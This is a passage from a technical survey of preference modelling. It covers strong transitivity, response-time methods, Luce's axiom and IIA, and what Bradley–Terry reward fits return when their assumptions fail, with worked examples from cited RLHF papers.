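| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

But differences in taste can't explain every set of choice rates. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. If everyone has a fixed ranking, at most 10% of people prefer B to A and at most 10% prefer C to B, so at least 80% must prefer A to C. In general, $p_{AC}$ must be at least $p_{AB} + p_{BC} - 1$. The same bound holds for anyone who chooses noisily but whose pair probabilities satisfy strong transitivity, and averaging over people preserves it. So if A beats C only 60% of the time, at least some people must find some comparisons harder than others.

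Si turns this reasoning into a statistical test that measures how far the observed frequencies are from the nearest set that a mixture of people could produce if each person's choices depended on a single utility scale. Si applies the test to the snack data and to an experiment on judging how similar images are. In both, differences between people explained the failures of strong transitivity well. This explanation fitted more of the real data and less of the randomly generated data than one based on comparison difficulty alone, so its better fit didn't come from greater flexibility. The pooled frequencies therefore don't require the comparisons to differ in difficulty, although they still might. Repeated answers from the same people could show whether an individual's choices violate strong transitivity.

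### When choices don't reveal which option is better

In all the models so far, the noise for each pair is symmetric, so an option that wins more than half the time has the higher utility. Without symmetry, that option can have the lower average utility. Suppose a person's momentary utility difference between A and B is +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. The person picks A 60% of the time, but the average difference is $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.2$, so B has the higher average utility. The same arithmetic applies when the two values belong to different people in a population. Even a much larger majority doesn't guarantee that A has the higher average utility. If A wins 99% of the time by 1 and loses 1% of the time by 100, B is still better on average.

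*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) starts from a general version of this result. If the noise can have any shape, choice frequencies don't reveal which of two options someone prefers. They give the probability that the momentary difference in utility is positive, but preference is defined by the average difference, which also depends on how large the positive and negative differences are.

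Defining the better option for a person as the one they usually choose amounts to using the median of the momentary difference instead of the mean. Medians need not add up across pairs, so they may not correspond to any set of utilities.

Skewed noise can arise naturally. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues consider a person choosing between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with probability 1/20 and otherwise nothing. The utility of receiving $m$ is $m^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 with the person's appetite for risk. The person takes the lottery only when $\alpha$ is above 1, which happens 40% of the time. Yet the lottery's average utility is about 0.05 higher than the sure payment's, because its utility is up to 2.31 higher when $\alpha$ is above 1 and at most 0.83 lower when $\alpha$ is below 1.

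This conclusion depends on how the utilities are scaled. The formula gives the sure payment a utility of 1 in every mood. If we instead give the prize of 20 a utility of 1 in every mood, every choice stays the same, but the sure payment becomes better on average, also by about 0.05. We can't tell from choices alone which scaling is right.

### What response times add

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that response time depends only on the size of the momentary utility difference, and that larger differences always give faster answers, though the analyst needn't know the exact relationship. This assumption also addresses the scaling problem, because it requires a scale on which differences of the same size always give the same response time, whichever option wins.

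Their test is to look at the answers given before some deadline and check whether A is ahead of B. If A is at least level at every possible deadline, A has at least as high an average utility. To see why, write $v$ for the momentary difference. The average is

$$\mathbb{E}[v] = \int_0^\infty \big[\Pr(v \ge k) - \Pr(v \le -k)\big]\, dk.$$

Answers given before a deadline are those where the difference exceeded some $k$ in either direction. If A is ahead at every deadline, the expression in brackets is never negative, so neither is the average.

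Suppose that out of 100 answers, 30 chose A and 10 chose B within one second. After two seconds, the totals were 50 and 25, and in the end they were 60 and 40. If A was ahead at every deadline, its average utility is higher. In the example with +1 and −2, the choices of B are faster because the utility differences behind them are larger. B leads at short deadlines and A leads in the end, so the test is inconclusive. An option chosen less than half the time is behind at the last deadline, so the test can give reason to doubt the majority choice but can never favour the other option.

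If the noise is symmetric, as in the logit and probit models, the test always identifies the better option, so an analyst who believes in one of those models loses nothing by using the test. Random variation in response times does no harm if it is unrelated to the utilities. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies make it harder to infer preferences from response times. If an annotator quickly picks the shorter reply out of habit, those choices look like strong preferences.

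Response times can also replace an assumption about the link. Suppose the noise is symmetric and has the same distribution for every pair, but its shape is unknown. Nobody has compared A with B, but both have been compared with C, which usually loses. The analyst finds the time by which the person has chosen B in exactly half of all B–C questions, say 1.5 seconds. Because the noise is symmetric, an answer takes this long when the momentary difference equals B's true lead over C. If the person has chosen A within 1.5 seconds in 88% of the A–C questions, the predicted probability of choosing A over B is 0.88. Without response times, the analyst would have to assume a particular link to get this number.

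With stronger assumptions about how people decide, response times can separate the utility difference from the noise scale. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence for one option builds up at an average rate equal to the utility difference $\Delta$, with random fluctuations, and the person answers when the total reaches $a$ or $-a$. The log odds of choosing that option are $2a\Delta$, and the average response time is $(a/\Delta)\tanh(a\Delta)$. A hasty person with $a = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 2$ chooses with the same probabilities as a careful one with $a = 1$ and $\Delta = 1$, because the log odds are 2 in both cases, but the careful person takes four times as long (0.76 units of time against 0.19). Using this difference to separate utility from noise requires that the fluctuations be equally strong in both people and that the recorded time include only the decision.

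*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets $a = 0.5$, which makes the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Dividing the average final evidence total by the average time then gives $\Delta$. The paper uses this ratio to adapt a reward model to new types of people from a few examples, and proves that choices alone are not enough to do this in general. It assumes that several annotators of each type share reward parameters.

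Even if the Bradley–Terry model is right, response times help estimate the utility difference in one-sided pairs. When the difference rises from 5 to 6 in this model, the choice probability rises only from 0.993 to 0.998, but the average response time falls by 16%. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) finds that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, the error of the usual estimator grows exponentially with the size of the true weights. The variance of an estimator that also uses response times grows only linearly. This estimator outperformed the usual one on synthetic and semi-synthetic benchmarks.

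### Strength signals in reward modelling

*ResponseRank*, which ranks answers by speed, avoids a detailed model of how people decide. It can use any signal of preference strength, as long as a stronger signal means a larger utility difference within each group of comparisons.

For each group, the method builds a ranking with the strongest preference at the top and an artificial item with a score of zero at the bottom. Each comparison's score $s$ is the reward of the chosen option minus the reward of the other one. The training objective is the Plackett–Luce likelihood, which fills the ranking from the top down and picks each item with probability proportional to $e^s$ among those left. Suppose two comparisons have scores of 1.7 and 0.5. The ranking that puts 1.7 first has a probability of

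$$\frac{e^{1.7}}{e^{1.7} + e^{0.5} + 1} \times \frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + 1} = 0.42,$$

while the ranking that puts 0.5 first has a probability of 0.17. Training therefore favours rewards that agree with the annotator's speed as well as with the choices. With a single comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can include answers that have no strength signal.

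As with Debreu's condition, a ranking of utility differences determines the sizes of those differences only if there are enough options. When more than one set of sizes is consistent with the ranking, the fitted sizes depend on the exponential formula and the neural network.

The researchers tested three signals on MultiPref, a data set with 5,323 prompts, 227 crowdworkers and four annotations per comparison. They measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, and averaged it over 30 training runs.

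| Strength signal | Result on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points above Bradley–Terry |
| Annotator's own rating, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points above, not statistically significant |
| Response time | Performed poorly |

When agreement was the signal, the method also matched the final Bradley–Terry result with about 30% fewer comparisons. But agreement among four people is itself choice data, a rough estimate of the population's pair probability. Four people may agree because they all have the same slight preference, so the signal can't distinguish a strong preference from a slight one that is widely shared.

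The method succeeded with simulated response times but did poorly with those recorded for MultiPref. *ResponseRank* suggests that the MultiPref times were uninformative because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several categories and write justifications. If so, the recorded time is a poor measure of how long the choice took, and developers who want to use response times would need to record the choice before asking anything else.

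Part of the method's benefit also doesn't come from information about preference strength. On held-out MultiPref data, even a model trained with random rankings did better than a Bradley–Terry model trained for the standard three passes through the data, apparently because the ranking loss reduces overfitting. On RewardBench 2, however, only informative signals helped. In simulated control tasks, where the signal was the true difference in reward, the method generally led to better policies, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

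## Independence of irrelevant alternatives, and why pairs cannot test it

People who fit utilities to pairwise comparisons often want to predict choices among three or more options. A transport planner may ask commuters to compare the car with the bus and then forecast what happens when a tram line opens. The pair probabilities don't determine that forecast, so analysts usually add an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959.

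### From Luce's axiom to the softmax formula

Call the set of options on offer a menu, and write $P(A \mid S)$ for the probability that someone picks A from menu $S$. Luce's axiom is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) of choice models. It requires the odds between two options to be the same on every menu that contains both:

$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(B \mid S)} = \frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}}.$$

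If every option has at least some chance on every menu, the axiom determines the whole formula. Take one option, say C, as a yardstick, and let $w_A = p_{AC}/p_{CA}$ be the odds of A against it, with $w_C = 1$. On a menu that includes C, the probability of A is $w_A$ times that of C, and the probability of B is $w_B$ times that of C, so the odds between A and B are $w_A/w_B$. On a menu without C the odds must be the same, because adding C wouldn't change them. The probabilities on any menu are therefore proportional to the weights, and since they sum to one,

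$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{w_A}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j} = \frac{e^{\beta u_A}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{\beta u_j}},$$

where the last step just writes each weight as $e^{\beta u}$. This is the softmax formula, which economists call the multinomial logit model, and with two options it becomes the Bradley–Terry model. With the earlier utilities of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C and $\beta = 1$, people offered all three should pick A 70.5% of the time, B 26.0% and C 3.5%.

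### What pairs can test

Pairs can test one consequence of the axiom. On the menu of A, B and C, the odds of A to B, B to C and C to A multiply to one, because each probability appears once on top and once underneath. Under Luce's axiom the pair odds are the same three numbers, so

$$\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}} \times \frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}} \times \frac{p_{CA}}{p_{AC}} = 1.$$

This triple product rule is the earlier condition that log odds sum to zero around a cycle, applied to three options. The snack data from the last section break it. People chose KitKat over M&M's at odds of 5.25 to 1 and M&M's over Fruit Snacks at 1.38 to 1, so the rule requires odds of about 7.2 to 1 for KitKat over Fruit Snacks. The actual odds were 1.6 to 1. So no set of choice shares from a menu of all three snacks could match the odds in all three pairs.

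So pair data can refute Luce's axiom, but they can't confirm it. The product rule only tests whether the pair odds are consistent with one another. Only choices from larger menus can show whether those odds stay the same when a third option is added. With ten options, there are 45 pairs and 968 larger menus.

### A car and two buses

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the classic objection to the axiom in 1960. In its best-known version, half of all commuters prefer the car to the bus, and the bus company then adds a second bus that differs only in colour. Bus riders don't care about the colour and split evenly between the two. Every pair probability is 1/2, the product rule holds, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three options the same utility. Softmax then predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, so the share who drive would fall from a half to a third, although we would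 expect it to stay at a half.

The table shows three populations in which everyone always follows a fixed ranking. All three have pair probabilities of exactly 1/2.

| Rankings in the population | Car | Bus 1 | Bus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six possible rankings, 1/6 each | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Car–bus 1–bus 2, car–bus 2–bus 1, bus 1–bus 2–car and bus 2–bus 1–car, 1/4 each | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Bus 1–car–bus 2 and bus 2–car–bus 1, 1/2 each | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

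The last row is odd for buses, but it would make sense for a compromise that everybody ranks between two extremes. Pairwise data can't distinguish these populations. The data can't even show which two options are the near-duplicates, because the car's results against each bus are the same as the buses' results against each other.

Pair probabilities do put limits on the larger menu. In any random utility model where a new option leaves the utilities of the old ones alone,

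$$\max(0,\; p_{AB} + p_{AC} - 1) \;\le\; P(A \mid \{A,B,C\}) \;\le\; \min(p_{AB},\, p_{AC}).$$

For the car, that leaves everything from 0 to 1/2. For KitKat in the snack data, it leaves 45% to 61%.

A three-way question can resolve the ambiguity with a small sample. If 50 out of 100 commuters choose the car from the full menu, that is about 3.5 standard errors above the 33 that softmax predicts. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) retells the bus problem and proves that best-of-three choices can also identify correlations between utilities, which pairwise choices cannot.

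### Yellott's theorem

In 1977 the psychologist John Yellott showed that when each option has a fixed utility plus independent noise drawn from the same distribution, only Gumbel noise satisfies Luce's axiom on menus of three or more. Pairwise choices can't identify the noise as Gumbel, because they depend only on the difference between two draws, and other distributions also have a logistic difference.

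The mirror-image Gumbel from the first section is an example. With utilities of 3, 2 and 0, it departs from the ordinary Gumbel only on the full menu:

| | Gumbel noise | Mirror-image noise |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 88% |
| A over C | 95% | 95% |
| A from all three | 70.5% | 72.6% |
| B from all three | 26.0% | 26.4% |
| C from all three | 3.5% | 1.0% |

Under mirror-image noise, the odds of A against C rise from 20 to 1 in the pair to about 70 to 1 on the full menu. The long tail is now on the low side, so when C wins a pair, it is usually because its rival had a very low draw. On the full menu, both rivals would need low draws at once.

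Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call the logit the only random utility model that satisfies IIA. This is true of the choice probabilities, as the derivation of softmax shows, but inferring Gumbel noise from IIA requires Yellott's conditions. The population with six equally common rankings satisfies IIA on its three options without any Gumbel draws. Adding the same random amount to every option's utility also changes the distribution of the utilities without changing anyone's choices.

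### Reward models trained on more than two replies

A developer who fits a reward model to pairs and then trains a language model to score well never predicts a choice from three replies, so this procedure uses no more of Luce's axiom than the product rule. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) agree in *RLHF and IIA* that the problem isn't pronounced in this standard setup. The problem appears when annotators pick the best of several replies or rank them. The usual loss for such data is the negative log of the softmax probability, and for a full ranking developers can use the Plackett–Luce likelihood from the last section. If the car and the two buses have equal scores, this likelihood gives probability 1/6 to ranking bus 1, the car and bus 2 in that order, a ranking that nobody in the population from Debreu's problem holds.

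The error can reverse the order of the scores. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 60% of people want one kind of reply and 40% want another, and nobody cares which reply of their preferred kind they get. When a menu holds two replies of the majority's kind and one of the minority's, the majority splits evenly, so its two replies get 30% each and the minority's gets 40%. Softmax fits these shares exactly by scoring the minority's reply $\log(4/3) = 0.29$ higher than each of the others. Fitted to pairs with one reply of each kind, it would instead score the majority's reply higher, by $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$.

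Xu and colleagues also prove a general version for unlimited data. Training favours the minority's kind of reply if the majority's kind makes up, on average, a larger share of the menus containing both kinds than the majority does of the population. For pairs that share is always 50%, so training favours the majority's kind. But if the language model that writes the replies produces the majority's kind 80% of the time, the share is 66% for menus of four, and training favours the minority's kind when the majority is 60% of the population. A language model that already pleases most people therefore makes the reversal more likely. In their simulations with these proportions, training on pairs produced a language model that wrote what the majority wanted, while training on larger menus produced one that wrote what the minority wanted.

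The same thing happened with a neural reward model and real text. The prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators and was instructed to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time. After training on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. After training on menus with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it picked the preferred answer in less than half of them. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer from these menus about 70% of the time, so each of the three was chosen only about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer. The experiment used only one prompt and deliberately unbalanced menus, and human annotators would probably care more about differences among the three longer answers.

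Xu and colleagues suggest that turning such answers into pairs might be more robust. Whether this works depends on what the annotators were asked to do. If they only name their favourite, each answer becomes a win for the favourite over each of the other replies, and in the 30–30–40 example the minority's reply still beats each of the majority's replies by 40 to 30. If they rank all three replies, 60% of them put both of the majority's replies above the minority's, and the pairs give the right order.

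Duplicates can distort the results of some methods even when all the data are pairs. Inclusive learning trains a language model so that the ratio of its probabilities for two replies matches the odds that people choose one over the other. If 60% of people prefer one kind of reply, each reply of that kind gets 1.5 times the probability of each reply of the other kind. The model then produces the majority's preferred kind 60% of the time if there are ten wordings of each, but only 13% of the time if the other kind has 100 wordings instead of ten. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long replies, because a long message has many more equivalent wordings than a short one. DPO avoids this error because it compares each probability with that of the reference model, which has already divided its probability among the wordings.

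### Arrow's condition, and options that appear twice

In voting theory, "independence of irrelevant alternatives" refers to a different condition, due to Kenneth Arrow. As Delemazure, Lang and Pierczyński word it, society's preference between two options should depend only on individual preferences between those two. This restricts the rule that combines people's preferences, whereas Luce's axiom restricts how people choose as the menu changes.

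A Bradley–Terry fit satisfies Luce's axiom by construction but can still violate Arrow's condition. Suppose 60% of people rank three replies B–R–G and 40% rank them R–G–B. If annotators compare only B and R, B scores 0.41 higher than R. If they compare all three pairs equally often, R scores 0.31 higher than B, even though no one's preferences have changed. This happens because R beats G every time, while B beats G only 60% of the time.

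*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports the same kind of reversal in a simulation of the full training procedure. With two possible responses, the trained policy almost always gave the one that most people preferred. When a third response was added to the data, the policy almost always gave the less popular of the original two. The majority's favourite won in both cases under a maximal lottery, a voting rule that selects each response with some probability, set so that no alternative beats the lottery by majority on average. But violating Arrow's condition isn't always a fault. Delemazure and colleagues show that in several settings, people's preferences about additional options help to estimate which of two options is better for society.

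A reversal is harder to defend when the added option is a copy. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (*Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, 2025) call a method robust to approximate clones if the change in scores from adding an option shrinks to zero as that option gets closer to an existing one. They require this only when the data show the true pair probabilities, and assume that each person values similar options similarly. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit with a penalty on large scores isn't robust. This fit orders the options by average win rate, so each copy counts as one more opponent.

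For example, suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 50% of the time, while B beats C 65% of the time. With equal numbers of answers for every pair, A scores 0.07 above B. Adding an exact copy of C puts B 0.10 above A, because B does better than A against C and those comparisons now count twice. This reversal can't happen if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly true and there is no penalty, because the fit then recovers the same utilities whichever options people compare. It requires pair probabilities that break the product rule, such as those of a population whose members have different tastes.

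Procaccia and colleagues correct for clones by weighting each comparison by how distinctive its two options are. They represent every possible option as a point in space, and an option's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other option in the data. A copy therefore takes most of its weight from the original. If C and its copy each get half of C's original weight, A's lead over B returns to 0.07. They prove that this weighted fit is robust to approximate clones.

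Choosing the weights requires information that the comparisons don't contain, because someone has to decide which options are close. In the bus example, judging closeness by the pair probabilities would make the car count as a copy too. In their case study, Procaccia and colleagues judged closeness using numerical representations of text from an OpenAI model. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and also played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they wanted to read about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave romance the highest average reward before near-copies were added to the data and art the highest afterwards, while the weighted fit barely changed. The researchers built this data set to show the problem, and they draw no conclusion about how common clones are in practice.

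### How often choices violate the axiom

In *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives*, Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016) statistically tested Luce's axiom on a variety of data sets, including clicks on types of Japanese restaurant in search results and the genres that people played next on a music service. In *When Big Data Meets Discrete Choice*, Tomkins answers the question of whether the axiom holds with "sometimes yes, sometimes no".

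When Luce's axiom fails, analysts often use the nested logit model, which groups similar options into nests. The chooser picks a nest and then an option within it, with a softmax at each step. Tomkins gives an example in which 90% of people take the bus and 10% cycle. If a second, identical bus is added, the axiom implies that the share of cyclists falls to about 5%. A nested model with both buses in one nest keeps it at 10% and gives each bus 45%. Analysts used to have to guess the nests, but Benson and colleagues devised an algorithm that learns them from choices on different menus. The model with learned nests fitted better than the ordinary logit, which is further evidence against the axiom in those data.

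A failure to find violations is weaker evidence. One standard test fits the logit model to the full menu, fits it again after dropping an option, and compares the estimates. If the axiom holds, they should differ only by sampling error. The training company Statistical Horizons discusses simulation studies in which the usual tests performed poorly even in large samples.

A test that looks for every possible violation and keeps its worst-case error low also needs a sample that grows exponentially with the number of options. A violation could occur on any menu, and the number of menus roughly doubles with each added option, from 1,013 with ten options to more than a million with twenty. A test for a particular violation can need a far smaller sample, as the example of the 100 commuters showed, but the analyst has to know which violation to test for.

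### One person and a population

Defenders of Luce's axiom can reply that it describes one person's choices, and that pooling different people's choices breaks it. Suppose half of all commuters choose the car over either bus 90% of the time, the other half do so 10% of the time, and each commuter obeys the axiom. When all three options are available, the first group takes the car 82% of the time and the second group 5%, which averages to 44%, while each bus gets 28%. The population's odds of choosing the car over a given bus are 1 to 1 when only those two are available, but about 1.5 to 1 when all three are.

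Pooled data can rarely refute this defence. Tomkins notes that mixtures of logit models can approximate every random utility model. Any pooled choices that fit a random utility model could therefore come, at least approximately, from people who each obey Luce's axiom but have different utilities.

The exception is a new option that makes an old one more popular. Suppose a café sells a small drink for $3 and a large one for $5.10, then adds a medium one for $5 that makes the large one look like a bargain. If more people now buy the large drink, no mixture of logit models can explain it, because in such a mixture a new option can only take customers from the others. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) note that consumer researchers have documented dozens of cases where an "irrelevant" third option changed preferences between the other two, though they doubt how far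 the effect extends.

The defence can also fail for a single person. Suppose someone drives on half of all mornings and takes the bus on the rest, depending on the weather. Adding a second, identical bus won't make them drive less, but the axiom predicts a fall from 50% to 33%. It is wrong because the weather affects both buses equally, so their noise isn't independent. For someone who drives 99% of the time, the axiom predicts a fall to 98%, which hardly matters. The axiom is safest for people who seldom waver, or whose reasons for wavering differ from option to option. To check it for a particular person, an analyst would need their repeated choices from menus of two and of three.

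Even if the axiom holds for every annotator, a developer can't assume that one softmax describes the annotators' pooled best-of-four choices. The simulated annotators in the Oppenheimer experiment differed mainly in whether they wanted a short or a long answer, and that difference was enough to reverse the scores.

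## What a Bradley–Terry fit returns when the model is false

When people differ in their tastes, or judge different pairs by different standards, the pair probabilities usually break the product rule. No set of utilities can then reproduce them, but the fitting procedure still returns one. With $n$ options there are $n(n-1)/2$ pair probabilities but only $n-1$ free utility differences. For 100 replies to a prompt, that is 4,950 probabilities and 99 differences, so when the model is false, the fit must lose much of the information in the pair probabilities.

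### From winners and losers to pair probabilities

Pukdee and colleagues start from the data instead of from utilities. A set of comparisons is a list of rows, each with a prompt, a winner and a loser. Take one prompt, and write $m_{AB}$ for the share of its rows in which reply A beat reply B. The conditional preference distribution consists of the numbers

$$\omega_{AB} = \frac{m_{AB}}{m_{AB} + m_{BA}}.$$

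The pair probability $\omega_{AB}$ is the share of comparisons between A and B that A won, and computing it doesn't require assuming that anyone has a utility function. If A beat B in 300 rows and lost in 100, then $\omega_{AB} = 0.75$. It would also be 0.75 if A had won three rows and lost one, because the share doesn't depend on how often people compared the two.

A Bradley–Terry model reproduces this distribution exactly when we can give each reply a positive number $h$ such that

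$$\frac{m_{AB}}{m_{BA}} = \frac{h_A}{h_B}$$

for every pair that people compared. Here $h$ plays the role of the weight $e^{u}$ (with $\beta = 1$, as in the rest of this section), and multiplying the ratios around any cycle gives the product rule.

The condition always holds if, for each prompt, we draw the winner from one distribution $p_+$ and the loser, independently, from another distribution $p_-$. The ratio above then splits into a part for A and a part for B, and the utility is $\log(p_+/p_-)$. For example, suppose a developer takes winners from a strong language model that writes replies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and losers from a weak one that writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The fitted utilities are 0.92, 0 and −0.92, and they fit perfectly. But nobody has judged any reply, so the utilities only describe how the two language models differ.

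Pukdee and colleagues also prove the converse, that any distribution that fits the Bradley–Terry model could have come from independent draws like these, though the data may have arisen in another way. They suggest using independence as a diagnostic. If an editor produces each winner by correcting the loser, the winner depends closely on the loser, and the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for those data.

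### The closest table the model can produce

To see what the fit does with a table it can't match, write $p_{ij}$ for the pair probabilities and $q_{ij}$ for the share of all comparisons that involve options $i$ and $j$. Pukdee and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the usual training loss equals

$$\text{constant} + \sum_{i<j} q_{ij}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij} \,\big\|\, \sigma(u_i - u_j)\big),$$

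where $\mathrm{KL}(p\|s) = p\log\frac{p}{s} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-s}$ measures how badly a predicted probability $s$ fits a true probability $p$. It is zero only if the two are equal. Fitting is therefore a projection: among all the tables that some set of utilities can produce, it picks the one closest to the true table. The distance counts each pair in proportion to how often people compared it, so two studies of the same people can give different utilities if they asked about different pairs.

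Differentiating the loss shows which features of the table survive. The derivative of one pair's term with respect to $u_i$ is $q_{ij}\,[\sigma(u_i-u_j) - p_{ij}]$. At the minimum these terms sum to zero for each option, which means that

$$\sum_{j \ne i} q_{ij}\,\sigma(\hat u_i - \hat u_j) = \sum_{j \ne i} q_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

The left-hand side is the option's share of wins predicted by the fitted model, and the right-hand side is its share in the data. The fit therefore matches each option's total number of wins, but it can be wrong about every pair as long as the errors for each option cancel.

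This assumes that every option has its own utility. If the score is instead a weighted sum of features, the fit matches the average difference in features between winners and losers, and even its predicted win totals for individual options can be wrong.

### Why uniform sampling gives the Borda order

Suppose people compare all pairs equally often, so that the $q_{ij}$ drop out. Add $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$ to both sides, as if each option had also played itself. The condition becomes

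$$F(\hat u_i) = \tfrac12 + \sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij}, \qquad \text{where } F(t) = \sum_j \sigma(t - \hat u_j).$$

The function $F$ is increasing and the same for every option, so one option has a higher fitted utility than another exactly when its pair probabilities have a higher sum, or equivalently a higher average. That average is the option's Borda score, named after a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. A penalty on large utilities adds another increasing term to $F$, so it doesn't change the order.

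Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this result for hidden context. They use the term for anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the model, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions.

The Borda winner can lose to another option by majority vote. Suppose 51% of people rank three replies A–B–C and 49% rank them B–C–A. A beats each rival with probability 0.51. But everybody prefers B to C, so B's Borda score is $(0.49 + 1)/2 = 0.745$, compared with 0.51 for A and 0.245 for C. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted utilities are 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C.

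| Pair | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| A over C | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

All three fitted probabilities are off by 0.18, yet each option's total is right. For A, both columns add up to 1.02.

There is a case for ranking B first, since nobody ranks it last and 49% of people rank A last. The reversal can also happen when the vote is less close. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, one option beats each of its two rivals 60% of the time and has the highest average utility, but the fit puts one rival first because it beats the other 90% of the time.

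Annotators who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 51% who prefer A pretend to prefer C to B, the Borda scores become 0.51 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.49 for B, and A comes first. Voting theorists have long known that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda rule, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward models have the same problem.

They also checked the theorem on simulated data with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 had a utility equal to their number. Options from 0.8 upwards had a utility of either twice their number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. The learned utilities closely followed the Borda scores. The option at 0.6 has a Borda score of 0.70, but the option at 0.9 scores only 0.50 because it loses to the options below 0.8 when its utility is zero.

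### How the choice of pairs changes the order

The fitted order can change when pairs are not sampled uniformly. Suppose people in the 51–49 population compare A with B $w$ times as often as each of the other two pairs. If A and B had equal fitted utilities, the condition for C would give each of them a fitted probability of 0.755 of beating C. The condition for A would then be $w(0.50 - 0.51) + (0.755 - 0.51) = 0$, or $w = 24.5$. A therefore comes first when $w$ exceeds 24.5. At $w = 100$, A's fitted utility is 0.03 higher than B's, and the difference stays below 0.04, the log odds of 0.51, however large $w$ becomes.

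An analyst with a short list of options can correct for uneven comparison frequencies by weighting the comparisons. If the pair A–B appears 100 times too often, giving each of its answers a weight of 1/100 restores the Borda order. Developers of reward models usually can't do this because most of their pairs appear only once.

When people compare replies written by a language model, the model's policy affects which pairs they see. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that the fitted reward therefore depends on that policy. If the policy writes reply $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and the developer samples both replies independently, then $q_{ij}$ is proportional to $\pi_i \pi_j$. The argument for the Borda order still holds with these weights, but the fit now ranks each reply by its probability of beating a random reply from the policy.

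In the 51–49 example, this puts B first if the policy writes C more than 2% of the time and A first if it writes C less often. Training on the first reward model teaches the policy to avoid C, the worst reply. A developer who then collects new comparisons from the trained policy might find that A now ranks above B, although no annotator has changed their mind. Munos and colleagues conclude that developers who repeat data collection and training have to relearn the reward model each time.

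### When people write their own prompts

So far, we have assumed that the same population answers every question. In practice, many developers collect comparisons from users who type a prompt and then choose between two replies to it. The people who judge replies may then differ systematically from one kind of prompt to another, which statisticians call confounding.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. Suppose experts make up 10% of users and prefer a technical reply 80% of the time, while the others prefer it 30% of the time. If the developer showed a specialised question to random users, the technical reply would win $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 35\%$ of the time. But if experts write 90% of such questions, it wins 75%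 of the time in the data, and the fitted utility difference changes from −0.62 to 1.10.

For a chatbot that will serve the same people asking the same questions, 75% is the more useful number. It becomes misleading when the developer treats it as the view of users in general, or when other people start asking specialised questions.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar borrow conditions from causal inference. When these hold, we can infer from observed choices how people would choose if someone else picked the question. Two of the conditions are demanding. First, among people with the same recorded characteristics, which pairs someone judges must be unrelated to how they would judge them. Second, every kind of person must have some chance of seeing every relevant combination of prompt and replies. If the second condition fails, collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

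Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's case study uses HH-RLHF, a public data set with two halves. Annotators chose the more helpful reply in one half and the less harmful reply in the other, and the prompts in the two halves are quite different. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial labels to each half based on the other half's standard. With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how strongly the standard depended on the type of prompt, and then test reward models on mismatched cases, such as judging the helpfulness of replies to harmful requests.

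The models received the standard as an input, but when the standard was perfectly linked to the type of prompt in training, accuracy on mismatched cases fell to just below 55% for all three designs, barely better than chance. Weakening the link improved accuracy. Giving each standard a separate output also helped, and helped more when training also discouraged the network from encoding which standard applied. These improvements required some mismatched cases in the training data. The problem is harder with real users because their objectives are usually unrecorded.

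A model that isn't given the standard has to blend the two. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half of the data and on both halves together. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, and counted how often each model scored the harmful reply higher than a safe one.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
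|---|---|---|
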